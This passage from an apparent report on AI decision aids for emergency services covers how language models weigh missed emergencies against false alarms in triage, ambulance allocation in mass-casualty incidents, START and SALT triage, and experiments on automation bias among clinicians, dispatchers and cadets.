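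Another reply is that when no answer is right, there is no mistake to catch. That is true of priorities but not of facts, so an aid could share its user's priorities and assess the facts independently. It could accept that a commander puts rescuers' safety first and still report that the commander has misjudged how fast the building is weakening. Users can also benefit from having their priorities challenged. A medic who habitually favors colleagues may never have noticed the habit, and might change after seeing what another medic would do.

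The program may also give trust too central a place. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that delegating is only one of several ways people handle a hard decision. They also follow rules, rely on routines or proceed in small steps. A medic unsure whether to search or stay could control the worst bleeding, look around for two minutes and then decide again. An aid that helped the medic do this might be more useful than one trusted to make the whole decision.

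The newer scoring method would make it easy to challenge a commander's judgment. Adams and colleagues note that once the model has rated the options, a program can compare those ratings with any number of target profiles. A commander could see the option that fits their own profile next to the ones that fit several trusted colleagues. If every profile leads to the same option, a dispute over priorities needn't delay the decision. If the options differ, the commander can see which attribute is responsible and reconsider. McVay and colleagues suggest future research on whether such software could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action and find alternatives that might work better.

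## Setting the cost of a missed emergency in language models

DARPA's program steers software by describing a person's attributes. An agency can also tell a language model how bad each kind of error is and let it decide what to recommend. The usual way to express this is a cost ratio, which is how many times worse one error, such as a missed emergency, is than another, such as a false alarm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such a ratio when advising fictional patients, one at a time, whether to go to an emergency department. An incident commander may face many casualties at once with too few ambulances, which changes how harmful a false alarm is.

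### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, *M* the cost of missing an emergency and *F* the cost of a false alarm, here an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of *pM*, and referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Referral is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

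*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), so anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of an emergency should go. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is 10 times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is ten in eleven, or about 91%.

Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency and still give different advice. A doctor with a ratio of 10 would refer the patient, while a doctor with a ratio of 2, whose threshold is 33%, would not.

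### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

The cases come from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 short case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as poor insurance, and misleading remarks from friends about the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

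In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. The tool also over-triaged 83 of 128 cases that needed only home care, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

The 64 responses cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Each condition appeared in two vignettes, one with test results and one without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed no emergencies in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook cases, including stroke and meningitis.

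The tool's explanations suggest it sometimes detected the danger. In one asthma case, it described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, then discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The tool may have underestimated the danger or given it too little weight, and its advice alone is not enough to tell which.

### Recovering a hidden cost ratio

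To distinguish between the two explanations, Yamin and colleagues asked each model two questions in separate conversations. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or a decision. The other asked for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not adjust its estimate to fit its decision.

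Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of an emergency of 5%, 12%, 18%, 30% and 60%, and refers the last three. Its threshold for referral lies between 12% and 18%. If the threshold is 15%, the model acts as though a missed emergency were about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85 ÷ 0.15).

Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic model, the two-option version of the choice model behind the wildfire managers' weights. It can be written as:

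P(refer) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp((1 − *p*)*F* − *pM*)]

The recovered ratio is *M* ÷ *F*, where *M* and *F* are the costs that best fit the decisions. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, because it compares a model's decisions only with the model's own estimates.

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. The researchers ran each model at three reasoning settings, which control how much it works through before answering, for a total of 18 configurations. They recovered the ratios from 1,248 versions of the vignettes and measured accuracy mainly on 576 of these, including the 64 clear emergencies. The 576 left out cases in which physicians wanted urgent care but were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department.

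| | Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, from its published answers | About 48% | About 10% |
| Other model families shown, no ratio stated | 94–100% | 12–28% |

In the smaller set, ChatGPT Health's figures amount to 33 missed emergencies and about 51 false alarms. Even a model with the worst combination of the other models' figures, catching 94% of emergencies with 28% false alarms, would miss about 29 fewer emergencies and raise about 92 more false alarms. Anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer that model to ChatGPT Health.

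All the models in this comparison ranked patients well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in performance to the models' implicit priorities.

When no ratio was stated, the recovered priorities ranged from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies. They varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. An agency that lowered the reasoning setting to get faster answers could unintentionally change how heavily the model weights missed emergencies.

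### Which models followed a stated ratio

The researchers then stated the costs in the prompt. For example, they told a model that a missed emergency cost 10 and an unnecessary visit cost 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, ranging from an unnecessary visit costing 100 times as much as a missed emergency to the reverse.

With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models closely followed the cost ratios in the prompt across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds. The two Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction at every setting, but by less than the ratios required, especially at extreme ratios. Stating the threshold instead of the costs produced similar results.

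A developer therefore has to check that a model follows the ratio, and can't do so by asking the model. In a companion paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to report the costs they would use in four kinds of medical diagnosis. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then measured how often each model's choices matched the choices implied by various cost estimates.

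| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs recovered from its choices | Recovered costs, with the true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The recovered costs described every model's behavior better than its own report did. Some of the agreement in the middle column may have been easy to reach, because the models almost always deferred in some tests.

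Deferring can be sensible when the penalty for it is small. If the penalty is 10 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, the best choice is to defer whenever the probability of illness lies between 5% and 50%. At an incident, deferring might mean sending a medic to re-examine a casualty. A model that nearly always deferred would be little help to a commander who had to load an ambulance.

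Supplying the true probability made the models' choices more consistent, but also changed their priorities. They deferred less, as though deferring now carried a larger penalty. A decision aid that passes a sensor's estimate to a language model could have the same side effect, so developers should infer the cost ratio from the complete system they plan to use.

### Other explanations for the missed emergencies

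Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden cost ratio doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. They couldn't query the version that Ramaswamy's team had tested, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. A change in priorities alone usually increases false alarms, so stating the ratio may also have made the model's decisions more consistent, although a test with only four emergency vignettes can produce sudden jumps. On the full set of 1,248, which counts the less certain cases as emergencies, the share caught rose by roughly 30% and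 false alarms increased slightly.

The way a test asks for an answer can also change the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patients' messages and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

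Many of the prose answers gave conditional advice, such as being seen the same day but going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scoring counted this advice as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A cost ratio recovered from such answers would therefore also depend on how they were scored. The ratios that Yamin and colleagues recovered from yes-or-no answers may not apply to an aid that holds a conversation with a medic.

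The correct answers are open to dispute. The physician who audited Fraile Navarro's study disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately. Whether someone "needs emergency care" depends partly on how much danger justifies a visit, so the label already includes a judgment about how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit.

A model's probability of an emergency may already reflect a judgment about how bad it would be to miss one. For the same patient, one model might report 90% because guidelines would send the patient to hospital, and another might report 10% because the patient will probably recover at home. Weighting missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms when acting on the first estimate would count the caution twice. It would be clearer to ask the model for the chance of a physical event, such as the patient's breathing failing within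 a day without treatment.

Newer chatbots still miss serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates don't show whether the models misjudged the danger or gave it too little weight, which is a reason to ask for probabilities as well as advice.

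### Choosing a threshold from local cases

The break-even rule works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of an emergency should turn out to have one. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their configurations were poorly calibrated, even though they ranked patients well.

Poor calibration can make a recovered ratio misleading. A model that refers every patient whose estimated chance of an emergency is above 15% appears to give missed emergencies nearly six times the weight of false alarms. But if it estimates 10% for patients whose actual chance is 50%, it will leave many patients with emergencies at home. The ratio describes only how cautious the model is relative to its own estimates, which may be too low.

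Yamin and colleagues propose using cases that local clinicians have reviewed to choose the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a hospital reviews 200 cases, 20 of which were emergencies. It considers a missed emergency 10 times as bad as a false alarm and compares three thresholds.

| Refer if the model reports at least | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
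| 30% | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 70 |

The break-even rule gives a threshold of 9%, but 30% has the lowest cost because this model overstates the danger. A 30% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so the hospital would have to give this model a ratio of 2.3 instead of 10 to get the results it wants.

A separate program could apply the 30% threshold to the model's probabilities instead. This is more dependable for models that respond weakly to stated costs, and a reviewer can easily check it. In either case, the hospital needs to repeat the exercise when its model or mix of patients changes. The best threshold can also depend on very few emergencies. In the example, two more misses at 30% would make 50% equally good.

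Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases is harder for disasters. Few services have reviewed enough mass-casualty cases, and patients from ordinary ambulance work may not resemble the victims of an explosion. Exercises could supply more cases, but their designers would decide how common each injury is.

### Ten casualties and three ambulances

A false alarm for a patient at home mostly means a wasted trip, but after a train crash it can take the last ambulance from someone who will die without it. The review *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* warns that too much over-triage can overwhelm hospitals and, like under-triage, cause deaths.

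The invented figures below are for ten casualties. Three ambulances are available, each with room for one patient, and everyone else must wait for a later trip.

| Casualty | Chance of needing emergency care | Survival if sent now | Survival if sent later | Gain from going now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| C | 80% | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
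| D | 70% | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| E | 50% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| F | 40% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| G | 30% | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| H | 20% | 98% | 93% | 5 points |
| I | 15% | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| J | 5% | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

With a ratio of 10 to 1, the break-even rule would send everyone whose chance exceeds 9%. That is nine of the ten casualties, which doesn't help the commander choose three. Selecting only three would require a threshold between 70% and 80%, which implies that a missed emergency is less than half as bad as a false alarm. With six ambulances, the ratio would have to be between about 1.5 and 2.3. The required ratio changes with the number of vehicles, even if the commander's view of the two errors stays the same.

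Adjusting the ratio would still not produce the best choice. It would result in sending A, B and C, for a combined gain of 0.75 expected survivors, while sending B, C and D would gain 1.05. Casualty A is almost certainly an emergency, but sending A adds little because A will probably die either way.

A better rule is to compare each casualty's gain with that of the best candidate left behind. With three ambulances, that candidate is E, so using an ambulance for someone else has an opportunity cost of the 20 points it would have added to E's chance of survival. A fourth ambulance could take E, and the opportunity cost would fall to F's 15 points. Hospital capacity matters too, because sending D to a hospital with no free operating room might help very little.

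The commander may also want to hold an ambulance for someone rescuers haven't found yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance they will soon free a person who would gain 50 points from going immediately. If they find nobody, C can still go, but the gain falls from 30 points to 26. Holding the third ambulance has an expected gain of (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 26), or 38 points, against 30 for sending C now. A model given only C's symptoms can't make that comparison.

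Scarcity may also change the priorities themselves. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion (2026)* models decision-makers who put more weight on the worst-off patients when resources are plentiful and concentrate on saving the most lives when resources are scarce. One of its examples is New York's guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic, whose primary goal was to save the most lives. By that reasoning, A might go first on a quiet day but wait after a train crash.

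### START and SALT

Medics at a disaster usually sort casualties with a fixed procedure instead of estimating each one's chances. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is the most widely adopted, according to Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*. The responder takes these steps:

1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who then starts breathing gets a red tag, for immediate treatment. Someone who doesn't gets a black tag, for the dead or those expected to die.
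3. Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. Anyone who has no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes more than two seconds to regain its color after being pressed, gets a red tag.
5. Anyone who can't follow simple commands gets a red tag. Everyone else gets a yellow tag, for treatment that can wait.

Each cutoff reflects a judgment about how many unnecessary red tags to accept in order to miss fewer emergencies. Lowering the limit to 25 breaths a minute would catch more people in danger but also give more red tags to people who could wait. START also doesn't account for the number of ambulances or rank casualties within a color. If A, B, C and D all had red tags and crews chose three at random, the expected gain would be about 0.83 survivors, compared with 1.05 if they chose the best three.

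SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving Intervention, Treatment/Transport) makes more allowance for scarce resources. *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation for Mass Casualty Incident Triage (2026)* describes a fifth, gray category for people who probably can't be saved with the resources available. Red casualties go first, followed by yellow, gray, green and black. If A is gray and B, C and D are red, a medic using SALT would put B, C and D first because they would gain most. The order of the colors is fixed, but the medic could reclassify A as red if more resources arrive.

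Fixed rules have advantages in a disaster. A medic can apply START quickly, and Hagiwara and colleagues point out that its objective criteria leave less room for bias. START performs fairly well but could be improved. The review *Management of mass casualty incidents* includes a study of 530,695 ordinary trauma patients, not disaster victims. In that study, START gave patients who later died a more urgent category than survivors about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. Moving patients over 75 from green to yellow improved the result slightly.

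People also make mistakes with START. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* cites a US study of 100 patients that found 12% over-triage and 33% under-triage. A language model could improve on these error rates without being perfect, but it has to work from what responders can see and measure at the scene.

### Language models on mass-casualty cases

ChatGPT performed poorly in an early test, assigning the correct START category to 61.4% of simulated patients, over-triaging 33.6% and under-triaging 5.0% (Franc, 2024). Its accuracy ranged from 45.8% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt. When ambulances are scarce, over-triaging a third of patients could do serious harm.

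Hagiwara and colleagues later tested six models on 54 expert-written cases and on sets of synthetic cases with the same mix of categories. The prompt described each category's urgency but didn't list START's steps.

| Model | Correct on expert-written cases | Correct on synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
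| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |

Three doctors could not tell the synthetic cases from the experts' cases, and models that did well on one set generally did well on the other. But Claude Opus 4 scored 26 points higher on the synthetic cases than on the experts' cases, so its synthetic score is a poor guide to its accuracy on the experts' cases. A program checked that each synthetic description matched the patient's vital signs, which may have made the important facts easier to find. The models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

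Even a perfect score would have limited use, because START is a short flowchart that ordinary software can follow without error once it has the vital signs. Hagiwara and colleagues used such a program to check their labels. A language model could help more by extracting vital signs from radio messages and medics' notes.

Collecting the facts is difficult for machines. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-vision models, not language models, in two field scenarios with 11 and 9 casualties. The vision models alone triaged 14% of casualties correctly. Combining their outputs using expert-written rules raised this to 53%, still far too low for a commander to rely on without a medic's check.

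Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are static and independent, whereas real casualties come from one changing incident. Disasters also make ranking harder. Yamin and colleagues showed that models can separate emergencies from other cases, but a commander with three ambulances has to choose among casualties B, C, D and E, who may all be emergencies.

A language model could estimate each casualty's chance of survival with and without immediate transport. Ordinary software could then assign the ambulances and repeat the calculation whenever an ambulance returned or a hospital filled up. The commander would still decide whether to aim for the most survivors or give extra weight to the worst off.

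A useful trial would give the model the same ten casualties twice, first with three ambulances and then with six, and compare its choices with those of experienced medics. It should also change one patient's breathing rate halfway through, to see whether the model revises the whole priority order or only that patient's triage tag.

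## Automation bias: experiments with emergency decisions

A decision aid with the wrong priorities does little harm if the people who use it notice its bad advice and reject it. In experiments, people often fail to do this, and the wording of the advice affects whether they do. People also reject good advice, which can be deadly too, so making commanders more skeptical of software in general isn't enough.

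### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a choice much like those a commander makes. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Sending medics to a violent man may get them hurt, and sending police to a nonviolent man may put him at risk. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

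One group decided without advice. The other four received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained the biased version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest the police regardless of race or religion.

Each version gave its advice in one of two styles. Prescriptive advice named an action, as in "our model thinks you should call for police help." Descriptive advice was a flag stating that the model had detected a risk of violence. If the model detected none, no flag appeared.

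The table shows how the man's race or religion changed the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased prescriptive advice | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
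| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

*Statistically distinguishable from 1.

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Participants showed no detectable bias without advice, so the biased recommendations created the disparity. Clinical expertise did not noticeably protect against it.

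Adam and colleagues also measured how closely participants followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians did so were 2.82 times as high. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). If clinicians would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, the recommendation would raise that to 55%, and the flag wouldput it at 27%. The uncertainty ranges for the two ratios do not overlap, so this difference is well supported. The evidence that flags removed the racial and religious disparity is weaker, because the corresponding ranges for clinicians overlap considerably.

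Good advice also had less effect when given as a flag. With the unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, and a flag by 1.57. Among non-experts, the flag had no detectable effect. Flags are therefore better suited to decisions that people already make well than to those where the software can detect a danger that people would miss.

The two styles differed in frequency as well as wording. Participants who received recommendations saw one for every call, while the others saw a message only when the model flagged a risk, so the missing messages may explain part of the difference in results. A flag can also hide a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a risk than to raise a false alarm, because someone has to choose how likely violence must be before the flag appears. A fire department that replaces "withdraw the crew" with "collapse risk"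 still has to decide when to show the warning.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as calling the police because a biased model recommends it. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning.

People have also followed wrong advice from models far more capable than GPT-2. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

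Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received the recommendations without inserted errors. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the gap in those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the flawed advice was worse than none. Models in late 2026 make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers wrote these errors themselves, so the trial still shows how physicians respond to a plausible mistake.

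Military trainees did better in an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide within seconds whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets could change their answers after receiving advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. A comparison group of 702 young adults with some university education had done the same task in 2022.

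In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Military training may explain the cadets' lower error rates, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

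People may also be more careful in their own jobs than in an online test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how they would respond if the chatbot made a dangerous error.

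### When checking declines

People most often skip checking automated advice when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias as a problem of limited attention. Following the advice without checking it lets an overloaded person attend to other tasks. An incident commander listening to three radio channels has more reason to skip the check than a physician reading a case at a desk.

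Time pressure can make the errors people make when they follow bad advice larger, even when it doesn't make them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment about whether the figure was above or below 25%. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it moved the experts' estimates in those cases further from the truth.

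People also check a tool less when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

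An invented example shows how a tool that is right 95% of the time can make the worst outcome more common. In it, software advises commanders on whether crews can stay inside burning buildings. Out of 1,000 buildings, 50 are about to collapse. The software gives correct advice for 930 of the 950 stable buildings but only 20 of the 50 dangerous ones, perhaps because its training data included few collapses. Without the software, commanders recognize 40 of the 50 dangerous buildings. With it, they follow all its warnings but recognize only 12 of the 30 dangerous buildings it misses, for a total of 32.

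| | Commanders alone | Software alone | Commanders with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary withdrawals | 95 | 20 | 20 |
| Crews left in a building about to collapse | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 95.0% | 96.2% |

Commanders using the software make more correct decisions than either the commanders or the software would alone. Compared with commanders working alone, they order 75 fewer unnecessary withdrawals but leave eight more crews in danger. Anyone who considers a missed collapse more than about nine times as bad as an unnecessary withdrawal (75 ÷ 8) should therefore prefer commanders to work without the software. To miss only as many collapses as they do alone, commanders using the software would have to recognize 20 of the 30 collapses it misses.

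The harm depends on which buildings the software gets wrong. If it were also right about 95% of the dangerous buildings, it would miss only two or three of them and would probably save lives. An agency buying such software should therefore ask how accurate it is on the rare cases, and test commanders and software together.

### Good advice that people reject

The best evidence from a working emergency service is about advice that went unused. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran a randomized trial at Copenhagen's emergency call center (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Software analyzed calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate indicated a cardiac arrest, the software alerted the dispatcher in half of the cases and suppressed the alert in the rest. Early recognition matters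 because the dispatcher can coach the caller through chest compressions before an ambulance arrives.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognized 77.5%. But showing dispatchers the alerts made no clear difference. Among the confirmed arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognized 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not. They missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens. Dispatchers who saw alerts were also no faster at recognizing arrests or starting compressions.

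The trial does not rule out a small benefit, since its results are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of about seven percentage points. The researchers had designed it to detect a 10-point improvement, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of these arrests. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 review, still found few studies that had tested such systems on live emergency calls.

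The dispatchers had reasons to doubt the alerts. About 82% were false, and according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software gave no explanation for its predictions. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both halves of the trial, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and made 1,519 more emergency dispatches, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Most people would probably accept that ratio on a quiet night, since total dispatches would rise by only 2.7%. During a disaster, those ambulances might save more people elsewhere. Dispatchers who ignore an alert may therefore be weighing missed arrests against extra dispatches differently, or they may have stopped noticing the alerts.

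Physicians have also gained little from a model that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those physicians scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions.

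Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate how often people rejected it. A trial counted as a rejection if the person did not change their answer after correct advice. The figures seem to include cadets who were right from the start, because the analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 that the design would produce if it included every easier trial with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

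They also cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce automation bias is to ask people to decide before they see the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But deciding first can also reduce the use of good advice.

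*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects under time pressure. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 seconds afterward to decide. In some cases, a display summarized the findings as the recording played. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

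Most clinicians had chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared, and in about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had already moved on to the next case. Having decided first, they rarely followed bad advice, changing only two of the 31 right answers that a wrong recommendation then contradicted. But they also kept most of their own mistakes, changing only 15 of the 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation then contradicted.

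Overall, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI support, and clinicians took no longer. The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, so these results do not clearly favor recommendations over the flags in Adam's experiment. In each experiment, the better style depended partly on whether people needed help with the decision.

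Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation can take more time than an emergency allows. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. A fire department could still ask commanders to state a strategy before they open the recommendation, since a few seconds rarely matter when choosing a strategy, but a warning that a roof is failing should appear immediately.

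### Alternatives, uncertainty and explanations

Showing a second option could keep a commander from treating the first as the only one. At East Palestine, the commander heard a one-sided case from human advisers and had nothing to compare it with. But there is little direct evidence that alternatives reduce automation bias. Some of Mastrianni's participants said a recommendation that contradicted their plan made them stop and think, even if it might be wrong. Another found the disagreement "discomfiting" and began to second-guess the decision. Comparing two plans also takes longer than reading one, so showing a second option is better suited to choosing a strategy than to ordering an evacuation.

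People can read a statement of how uncertain the advice is in a moment, but they may not know what to do with it. When Mastrianni's team showed physicians a draft display with a "medium risk" rating, one asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Showing the probability next to the threshold for action would answer that question. For example, the screen could show a 20% chance of collapse next to the department's rule to withdraw at 10%, and the commander could then dispute either number.

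Software can also withhold advice when it is unsure. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives (missed conditions). The clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as reassurance. Withholding advice adds no reading time, but it could be a poor choice for incident commanders, for whom missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

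*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably prevent automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they help when checking the software's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In Copenhagen, an alert could have quoted the caller's words about the patient's breathing, and the dispatcher could have checked with one question. A paragraph on why a fire will probably cross a ridge would take longer to read, and a commander might have no quick way to check it.

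### Training with deliberate errors

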